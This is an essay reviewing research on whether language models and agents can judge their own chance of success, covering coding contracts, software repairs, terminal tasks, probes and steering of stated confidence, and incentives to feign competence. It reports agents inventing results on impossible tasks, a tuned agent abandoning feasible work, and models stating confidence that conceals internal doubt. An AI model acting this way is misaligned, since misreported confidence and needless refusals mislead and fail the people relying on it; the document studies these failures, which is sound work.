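When a nurse asks a model for a dose, she gets the answer and the model's confidence together and can still ignore both. But if she asks it to repair the ward's prescribing software, which has started rounding children's doses wrongly, it will already have changed the files by the time it reports how sure it is of the repair. Developers call a model an agent when it does work like this in many steps, running programs and editing files as it goes. If the agent will probably fail, the nurse would rather know beforehand, so that she can give the job to an engineer.

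The argument about trust relies on the same kind of self-assessment, since a sender can only stay silent or turn down work if it recognises its limits before it begins. In-advance confidence is the probability of success that a model states before it attempts a task. Most calibration tests measure confidence in an answer the model has already produced and can check for mistakes. Before it starts, the model has only the task description and whatever it has learned about its own abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's in-advance confidence was far too high when it predicted how many open conjectures it would settle.

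### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in one attempt. The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers warned the models that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". They also switched off hidden reasoning, because a model might otherwise write the whole program before stating its confidence.

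Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most models were somewhat more confident on tasks they could solve than on tasks they couldn't, so their AUROC was above 0.5. AUROC tended to improve with ability only among the Claude models, although most of them had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models.

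### Nine contracts in a row

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had models make decisions as well as predictions. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one programming task. If the model accepted, it gained $1 for a working program and lost $1 for a faulty one. It stated its chance of success along with each decision, and it could see its earlier decisions, programs and results. Half of the tasks were within its ability, so accepting everything and declining everything both earned nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it could do would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

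The experiment used 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a run of failures did not help predict whether the next task was solvable. But a model could learn how often it failed, and its instructions were to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

Some models learned to decline contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the share it would have accepted with perfect self-assessment. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. After eight contracts, every model still predicted on average that it would succeed more than half the time.

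Discrimination improved only slightly in most models, and not at all in Claude Sonnet 3.5. Profits could rise anyway because the models had not been using the discrimination they already had. If a model accepts a share h of the solvable tasks and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

(h − f)/2.

Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and 80% confidence to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.65. If it accepts whenever its confidence is above 50%, it accepts everything and earns nothing. If experience makes it cautious enough to accept only the tasks it rated at 95%, it earns (0.7 − 0.4)/2, or 15 cents per contract, with the same AUROC. A model with no discrimination would gain nothing from such caution, because h and f would fall by the same amount.

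Solvable and unsolvable contracts were probably easier to tell apart here than in ordinary work. To make half of the tasks solvable for every model, Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that none had. This excluded 676 tasks that only some of the models had solved, and a model near the edge of its ability would presumably find those harder to judge.

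### Reasonable decisions based on inflated estimates

A model can accept too many contracts because it overestimates its chances of success or because it decides badly given its own estimate of them. Barkan and colleagues tested the second possibility by finding, for each model and each level of winnings so far, the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the decisions, so the models acted consistently on their stated estimates, but those estimates were too high.

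The thresholds also show how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the model's winnings and u(w) is the value it places on them. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts only above 75%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −3, so losing a dollar matters three times as much to it as gaining one. The nurse weighs a wrong dose against a right one in the same way. All the tested models were risk-averse in this sense, and Barkan and colleagues use this to explain why a modest fall in confidence led to a much larger fall in the number of contracts accepted.

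They also treat the rise of u with winnings in every model as a sign of rationality. This is weak evidence, because the equation guarantees the rise for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The consistency of the decisions is better evidence, although a model that accepts nearly everything would pass that test easily. Each model also wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line, which may have made them more likely to match.

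Correcting the estimates would therefore improve the decisions, but not perfect them. Risk aversion partly made up for overconfidence in this experiment. A model with accurate estimates that still required a 75% chance of success would decline a contract with a 60% chance, even though that contract is worth 20 cents on average.

### Confidence while the work is under way

An agent could make up for a poor initial estimate by revising it as it works. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models and settings 499 real software bugs to fix, with up to 70 tool calls for each bug. After each call, the agent estimated how likely it was to eventually succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its fix.

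Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked on a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the agents' estimates to improve with familiarity. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, but later it also rose on the tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submission than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the rest, although reasoning models had been much better calibrated at guessing ages at death.

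In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder repairs. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate. Before the attempt, this copy could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, and afterwards the finished repair. The table gives the average estimates.

| Estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
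|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After a quarter of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After half of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After three quarters of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| *Actual success rate* | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap for finished work, predicting 77% and achieving 22%. The estimates it made before starting were even further off, and they averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

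Models' confidence fell during the work about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so for the most part the drop didn't reflect growing insight. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more in its successful attempts. Halfway through, its average estimate was only 10 percentage points too high, but its AUROC was 0.52, so stopping the attempts with the lowest confidence would have worked little better than stopping attempts at random. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first quarter and the halfway point.

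Seeing the finished repair did not help the models tell good repairs from bad ones. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 when they judged finished repairs and 0.53 to 0.64 when they estimated in advance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair draws attention away from what makes the task hard. The differences could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks, but there is no sign that a user gets a better estimate by waiting for the result.

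### Asking the agent to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for problems in the repair before estimating the chance that it worked. In one case, a one-line change was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier, but the repair failed. In an ordinary review, the copy had estimated an 85% chance that it worked. When told to look for problems, the copy found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

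On average, this instruction lowered all three models' estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points, which made them less overconfident. Lower estimates are more useful only if they fall further for failed repairs than for successful ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 points for failed repairs and 11 for successful ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked about as well. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 and 5. These two models may have found real faults, though chance could explain either difference. The fault-finding reviews cost 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for reviews without the instruction.

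A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before starting work about whether the repair would succeed, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### People and chatbots reviewing their own scores

People usually learn something about their ability by doing a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on this. Both predicted their scores after a practice round with feedback, then estimated them again at the end. One task was to guess what 20 quick sketches showed, and another was to answer 22 trivia questions with two possible answers each.

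| Task | Participant | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
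| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise 10 of the 20 sketches but recognised fewer than one, and it was even more confident after it had finished. It had seen the right answers to five practice sketches, most of which it had probably got wrong. ChatGPT-4's predictions were off by about 1.5 sketches on average, compared with about 3 for people, but after the task it overestimated its score by 3.6.

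People's estimates of their own scores became more accurate after the sketches but not after the trivia, because they lost too much confidence and put themselves below the 11 points that guessing would earn on average. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard an answer was to find, while chatbots lack such experiences. Claude Haiku 3.5 doesn't fit this explanation well, since its estimates improved after the trivia and again in a test about life at an unnamed university. Claude Sonnet's estimates improved after the trivia but got worse in the university test. All of these chatbots are now old, and a hundred runs of one chatbot vary less than a hundred people do.

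### Newer models on terminal tasks

In *Blind Spots* (autumn 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary tested three open models on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server. They showed each model only the description of a task and asked for its chance of success. They then had each model attempt every task up to 32 times, so they could compare its single estimate with its actual success rate on that task.

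On a set of 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the three models overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points, respectively. All three lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

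The estimates seem to reflect the tasks more than the model attempting them. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 predicted about 86% success and solved 73% of the tasks in a single attempt, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted about 80% and solved 42%. Both models predicted an 88% chance of success on one task, which GLM-5.2 then solved in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B did sometimes give low estimates for tasks it usually failed, such as 18% for one it solved once in 32 attempts.

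Some tasks are impossible for anyone, such as recovering eleven records when only five ever existed. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) changed Terminal-Bench tasks so that no agent could properly complete them as described, and gave GPT-5.5 a way to abandon them. The model identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases, but it abandoned the task on its own, with the right reason and without inventing a result, in only 26. Recognising a problem led to the right action less reliably here than in the contract experiment, perhaps because that experiment asked for a decision on every task, while an agent in the middle of its work has to decide for itself to stop.

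Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software for GPT-5.5, without retraining it. Selecting versions only for proper refusals raised the score on the search tasks from 45% to 94%. In a similar experiment with customer-service tasks, the version selected this way was no better at refusing new impossible tasks, and its success on new feasible ones fell from 59% to 28%. Users are also worse off when an agent gives up on work it could have done.

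### The right task or the right attempt

A high overall AUROC can hide an agent's inability to tell whether its current attempt is going well. Suppose an agent tries two repairs ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the first and once on the second, and it always states 90% confidence for the first and 10% for the second. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But for each repair, it gives failed and successful attempts the same confidence, so its AUROC on that repair alone is 0.5. Someone could use its confidence to decide which repair to give the agent, but not whether to stop an attempt in progress.

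*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separately measured how well an agent's confidence ranks different tasks and how well it ranks attempts at the same task. The agent did chores through text commands in ALFWorld, a simulated household. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and stated at every step how likely its attempt was to succeed. Over the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.825 between tasks and 0.606 between successful and failed attempts at the same task. Only 20 tasks had both kinds of attempt, so the true within-task figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.70. Part of the gap may also come from averaging, since the between-task figure uses each task's mean confidence, which is less noisy than a single report. Later training to predict failure improved the ranking of tasks but did not measurably improve the ranking of attempts.

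Before the first action, every attempt at a task starts from the same position, so no agent could be expected to rank the attempts by their chance of success. This agent could hardly rank different tasks at that point either. With randomness in its output switched off, it put its chance of success at exactly 50% for each of 64 tasks. It could rank them only after the household had responded to its first command, which is too late to decide whether to accept the work but early enough to save most of the effort.

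The length of an attempt can inflate AUROC too. Late steps in ALFWorld come mostly from failing attempts, so when Hathidara pooled all the steps, a formula that used only the step number scored a higher AUROC than the agent's confidence. Over the first three steps, the formula did no better than chance.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to change its plan, which makes early confidence less informative. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered difficult questions, most of which required long web searches. Stated confidence at the end of a search had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure computed from token probabilities exceeded 0.60.

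In one of the three tests, 87% of the searches changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes. For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, then jumped to 85% when it opened a page about the right man. The earlier figures were for lines of search it later abandoned. Across all the tests, confidence began to track success only after the last change of direction, even among questions of similar difficulty.

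Final confidence was much more informative in these searches than in the software repairs. An agent can check a candidate headmaster against every clue, but a repair can look right and still fail a test the agent has never seen. Li and colleagues recommend letting a search finish and starting again if the final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting it. This is reasonable for a search, because a failed one wastes only time and computing. On the ward, the agent would have to work on a copy of the prescribing software, because a failed repair to the real software could change children's doses before anyone checked the agent's confidence.

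## What a model's stated confidence is a report of

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its results shows how far off the figure is, but not what produced it. There are three main hypotheses, and each gives a nurse different reasons to trust or doubt a model's claim to be 90% confident.

According to the estimate hypothesis, the network computes something like a probability that its answer is right, and its stated confidence reports that estimate, perhaps with some error. If so, stated confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as any other signal in the network does. It should also be the same for a given answer, no matter who proposed it.

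According to the commitment hypothesis, a model's stated confidence expresses how ready it is to stand by its answer. If so, stated confidence should predict whether the model will withdraw the answer when given the chance better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

According to the imitation hypothesis, a model reproduces the way people talk about confidence. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model learns how people express certainty but not how often those people are right. This is a position paper from a company that promotes a different type of model, and it doesn't test the claim. If the claim is true, stated confidence should change with the wording of the request, and it should be lower on questions that people find hard, whether or not they are hard for the model.

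More than one hypothesis can be true at once. A model's stated confidence could start as a rough estimate, rise because the model has already given its answer, and end up at 95% because people often say "95%".

### Stand-ins for an internal estimate

Researchers can't observe an internal estimate directly, so they use stand-ins, such as the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the model can't word it in several ways.

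Another is agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and sees how often the answers match. For free text, a common version is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all give 300 milligrams in different words, H is 0. If five give 300 and five give 200, H is 1.

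Agreement among repeated answers is only a proxy for the model's confidence. The share of those answers that are right is also a proxy, though calibration methods typically use it in place of confidence, as Li, He and colleagues point out in *From Sampling to Cognition*. A model that has learned a wrong dose may give it fifty times out of fifty, which makes agreement perfect and the share of right answers zero. The network doesn't have to compute either number when it answers once.

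Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence and called the match between them "confidence-probability alignment". *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined this match in 30 models from three families. It measured internal confidence with token probabilities on eight classification tasks and with a measure based on semantic entropy on two free-text tasks. For classification, it assessed separately whether the two kinds of confidence rise and fall together from item to item, whether they are about the same size, and how well calibrated they are. If a model's token probabilities for two answers are 40% and 70%, and its stated confidence is 85% and 95%, the two kinds of confidence rank the answers the same way but differ by 45 and 25 points.

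Stated confidence was, on average, weakly associated with token probabilities from item to item, though the association was stronger on easier items and in more capable models. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants, often stated higher confidence than the base models they came from. Their stated confidence sometimes matched the ranking of token probabilities more closely, but its values were further from those probabilities and worse calibrated. The paper compares stated confidence to a lossy channel that preserves some of the internal ranking but not the level. These results modestly support the estimate hypothesis, to the extent that token probabilities are a good stand-in for the model's internal estimate.

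### Reading accuracy from the network and steering the report

A third stand-in comes from a network's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token before producing its output. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict something such as whether an answer will be right. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

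In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted probes to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when it had to rate itself without solving the problem, and explained up to 85% of the variation. The directions the two probes found were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that stayed below 0.04.

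Two quantities can be related even if their probes are at right angles. If two of the numbers in a network always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only one is at right angles to a probe that reads only the other, yet their readings always agree. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets.

They then changed the stated confidence by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs. To find the direction, they asked for confidence under 11 framings that encouraged figures from very low to very high, and averaged the difference in activations between high and low reports. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's mean stated confidence was 18% with a strong downward push and 86% with an equally strong upward one.

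Finally, Miao and Ungar steered the model's stated confidence on each question towards the accuracy probe's prediction. On the maths test, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. They describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, although these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

Miao and Ungar conclude that these models have the knowledge they need and fail only to report it, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They fitted the accuracy probe with an answer key, which the model doesn't have, and the probe may just have learned which kinds of problem the model tends to get wrong. The result doesn't show that the model itself uses this information. Steering doesn't show it either, since the researchers could have given the probe's figure to the user directly. A hospital with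 access to a model's internals might still find such a probe very useful.

The wording of the request mattered too. Miao and Ungar computed directions for confidence and accuracy from differences between high and low cases. The cosine between the two directions was up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the same request also asked for a solution. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning. But their request asked for the confidence figure first, and they took the readings before the model had written anything, so any interference could only have come from the prospect of having to solve the problem. The effect may also be limited to small models, because in Meyer and colleagues' test DeepSeek Flash was better calibrated when it gave its confidence together with its answer.

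### Whether the model stands by its answer

Information that a researcher can extract from a network may play no part in what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for signals that affect behavior. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the others right. The probability it had given its original answer, after rescaling, predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did. When that probability was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain.

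To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3, an open model from Google, along the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. However, the researchers had sorted the cases by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of the abstain option. The steering may therefore have changed the choice between answering and abstaining directly, rather than through a separate sense of confidence.

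GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and two other models also rated their original answers in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The ratings and the token probabilities each improved predictions of whether a model would abstain, even when the other was already available. The ratings predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

Their ECE was 0.16 to 0.27. Kumaran and colleagues then rescaled the ratings to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, which reduced the ECE to 0.032 or less in every model but left AUROC unchanged. In GPT-4o, the ECE fell to 0.001 while AUROC stayed at 0.55. Its ratings were then much like those of Sender A, whose single figure was right on average but didn't help in choosing between answers.

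Ratings that predict abstention but say little about correctness suggest the commitment hypothesis. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested it on eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without any hint of a later choice. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Kumaran calculated

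gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

Across 46 combinations of model, test, instructions and rating format, the gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for token probabilities.

A gap of this size is compatible with the estimate hypothesis. Sender B in the earlier example gave 90% to half of its answers and 30% to the rest, and was perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of 0.81. If B stood by every answer above 75% and withdrew the others, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap would be 0.19, even though every confidence B stated was an accurate estimate.

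Kumaran addresses this problem by removing from the ratings whatever token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence reflects commitment and is independent of correctness.

Random error could produce the same pattern. The rating may be an imperfect estimate of the chance of being right, and the model may later base its decision on the same estimate. Once token probabilities are controlled for, most of what remains in the rating is error, which predicts the decision but not correctness. Similarly, a pharmacist who wrongly remembers a dose as well established will say "I'm sure" and also dispense it. His statement and action agree because both rest on the same mistake, not because he has a separate urge to commit.

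Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's internal activations. Right after the model had answered, but before it was told it could abstain, a probe predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the signal that predicts the decision therefore appears only after the model has answered. Steering along the part of the confidence direction not shared with token probabilities also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained, mainly when the steering was towards low confidence.

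In four reasoning models, the median gap for stated confidence was also 0.16, but token probabilities did not clearly predict correctness better. Stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. A reasoning model may be uncertain at many points in its reasoning, and the probability of its final answer captures little of that uncertainty. Kumaran does not deny that stated confidence carries some information about whether an answer is correct, even in the other models.

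### The model's own answer and the user's

If stated confidence expresses commitment, a model should be more confident in an answer merely because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this by presenting the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. The test used multiple-choice questions and six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

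| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" when asked if the answer is right | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Rating in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise the effect as an increase in confidence of up to 26%. Individual models could differ by more, and Qwen3 30B's ratings in words differed by 46 points. On tests without multiple-choice options, the average difference was between 7.5 and 19.6 points. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result.

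A model could have a good reason to trust its own answers more, since it normally gives the answer it finds most likely. But in the multiple-choice test, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, including the three wrong ones. The models may have applied a sensible rule to false information about who chose the answer. Even so, confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, depending on the measure, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The same effect may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's 96% average confidence in HaluEval, where the researchers told it that supplied answers were its own.

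Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points on average in the six open models. It worked because these models were overconfident, and it could make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

They also separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Measured on token probabilities, instruction tuning raised the ECE by an average of 13.1 points, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively. Most of the loss of calibration therefore came from instruction tuning and would remain if a developer dropped the chat format.

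### Evidence for imitation

People also tend to defend what they have said, so a model that imitated them might show the same preference for its own answers. Other results fit imitation too. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence. Dai and Wang found that models keep giving the same few confidence figures. In Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tasks, two models both gave 88% for a task that one nearly always solved and the other never did. If a model learned from other people's remarks about difficulty, its figures would follow how hard a task sounds, regardless of who attempts it.

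But models don't copy people exactly. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* describes how models' use of such phrases diverges from human usage collected from psychology and decision science. This counts against simple imitation, although later training could have changed habits that began as imitation. Imitation also doesn't easily explain the results from Gemma 4, because if the question alone triggered a habitual way of speaking, the signal should be nearly as strong before the answer as after it.

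The evidence best fits the view that a model's stated confidence combines a weak estimate of whether it is right with something else that the model also acts on. The wording of the request and the model's training then raise or lower the confidence it states. How much each of these contributes probably varies between models. Most experiments that looked inside a network used small or mid-sized open models, so they do little to explain why some of the newest commercial models are much better calibrated.

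### Poor self-assessment or lack of candour

Suppose a network contains an accurate signal of when it is wrong, but the model states 90% confidence every time. If that signal counts as the model's own estimate, the fault is in candour; if it doesn't, the fault is in self-assessment. Competence isn't at fault in either case, because the model is right equally often whatever confidence it states.

When a model says it is confident but its internal state predicts an error, one reasonable test of its candour is whether it acts on that internal signal. Suppose a pharmacist's pulse quickens whenever he is about to give a wrong dose, but he never notices. A colleague with a heart monitor could predict his mistakes, but the pharmacist hides nothing when he says he is sure, because he is only a poor judge of his own accuracy. If he instead tells customers he is sure but quietly looks up the same doses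 for his own children, he has doubts and is not being candid about them.

By this test, an accurate probe alone shows only that the monitor works. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a probe for correctness in Gemma 3 could predict abstention beyond what token probabilities and stated confidence already predicted, and found that it could not (AUROC 0.51). The probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, but there was no sign that the model was acting on a more accurate estimate than it reported. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models' decisions were also consistent with their stated estimates, even though those estimates were too high.

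However, token probabilities helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the ratings, so some doubt that affected the models' behaviour was missing from what they said. The signal missing from the ratings therefore looks mostly like a failure of self-assessment and, to a lesser extent, a failure of candour.

If, as the commitment hypothesis holds, "90%" means that the model is very ready to stand by the dose, it may be an accurate report of the model's state. It would still misinform the nurse, who asked how likely the dose was to be right.

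### Calibrated probabilities behind flat assertions

Much of the time, a model gives no figure for its confidence. People mostly express confidence in phrases such as "fairly confident", as Liu, Zong and colleagues note in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), and models often leave out even those. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* uses the term "epistemic miscalibration" for wording whose assertiveness doesn't match the model's internal certainty. Its experiments found a large mismatch between how assertive models' wording was and how accurate their answers were. That result alone can't show whether the models had doubts they didn't express or had no doubts.

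*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that a model shouldn't state uncertain answers flatly, even if its internal probabilities are good. In one example, a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but every reply reads "The answer is X." The paper compares this to a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and tells the patient "You definitely have X". The doctor's private estimate may be accurate over many patients, but each patient hears a certainty that the doctor doesn't have. DeVilling therefore wants the force of an assertion to match the evidence for it.

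A defender of plain assertion can answer that "The answer is X" doesn't claim certainty, whereas "The answer is definitely X" does. When a colleague says that the pharmacy closes at six, nobody takes this as a guarantee. Listeners judge plain statements by what they know of the speaker's record, and hedging every sentence would tell them little, particularly as "probably" means different things to different people. Valuing hedges can also lead people to prefer the less informative speaker. DeVilling, for example, prefers a forecaster who says "It might rain" to one whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, though the 60% figure is more informative.

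This reply works if the listener knows the record and every answer is equally uncertain. Suppose the 50 questions were about doses. A nurse who took the plain answers as certain would act on all of them, gaining 35 and losing 45. If she knew that 70% were right, she would act on none of them and lose nothing, and hedging every answer would not help her further.

The reply fails when the model's confidence varies between answers. Suppose the model is 95% confident in 25 of the answers and 45% confident in the other 25, and both figures are accurate. It still gets 70% right on average, but it states every answer equally plainly, so a nurse who knows only its track record again acts on none of them and gains nothing. If the model hedged the weaker answers, she could act on the other 25 and gain an average of 20. The model's probabilities are equally well calibrated whether or not it hedges,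 but she can use them only if it does.

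## When the sender gains by appearing competent

A model may state every answer in the same plain way out of habit, but a sender can also have a motive for hiding its doubts. The earlier argument that doubts about competence do little harm depends on the sender wanting the receiver to act well and losing nothing by staying silent. A consultant whose next contract depends on seeming knowledgeable meets neither condition. He may claim to know more than he does even if he judges his own knowledge perfectly.

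Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, quote Daryl Morey's account of a job interview at the consultancy McKinsey. The interviewers told him he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. He said that was because he wasn't certain, and they replied that clients were paying $500,000 a year, so he had to be sure.

### An expert who wants to look competent

The main example in the published version of Backus and Little's *I Don't Know* (2020) is a regulator who must decide how strictly to limit emissions of a chemical, and asks an expert whether it is harmful. The expert is either good or bad, and he knows which. Existing research either answers the question or doesn't. A good expert learns the answer if there is one, and otherwise learns that nobody can know yet. A bad expert can't make sense of the research, so he learns neither whether the chemical is harmful nor whether the research answers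 the question.

The regulator chooses a level of strictness a between 0 and 1, and loses (a − ω)², where ω is 1 if the chemical is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Her best choice of a is the probability she assigns to the chemical being harmful, so she sets moderate limits when nobody knows. She makes the best decisions on average if every expert without an answer says "I don't know". But the expert cares mainly about how likely she thinks he is to be good after everything she learns.

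Suppose 60% of experts are good, a third of questions are answerable, and 60% of such chemicals are harmful. In 150 consultations, a good expert faces an answerable question 30 times and an unanswerable one 60 times, and the regulator gets a bad expert the other 60 times. If everyone is honest, "I don't know" comes from 60 good experts and 60 bad ones, so it lowers her estimate that the expert is good from 60% to 50%. In general, with a share g of good experts and a share e of answerable questions, the estimate after an honest "I don't know" is

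g(1 − e) / (g(1 − e) + 1 − g).

Only good experts ever know the answer, so an expert who claims to know it looks certain to be good. If nobody checks, every expert who doesn't know would therefore rather make up an answer than say so.

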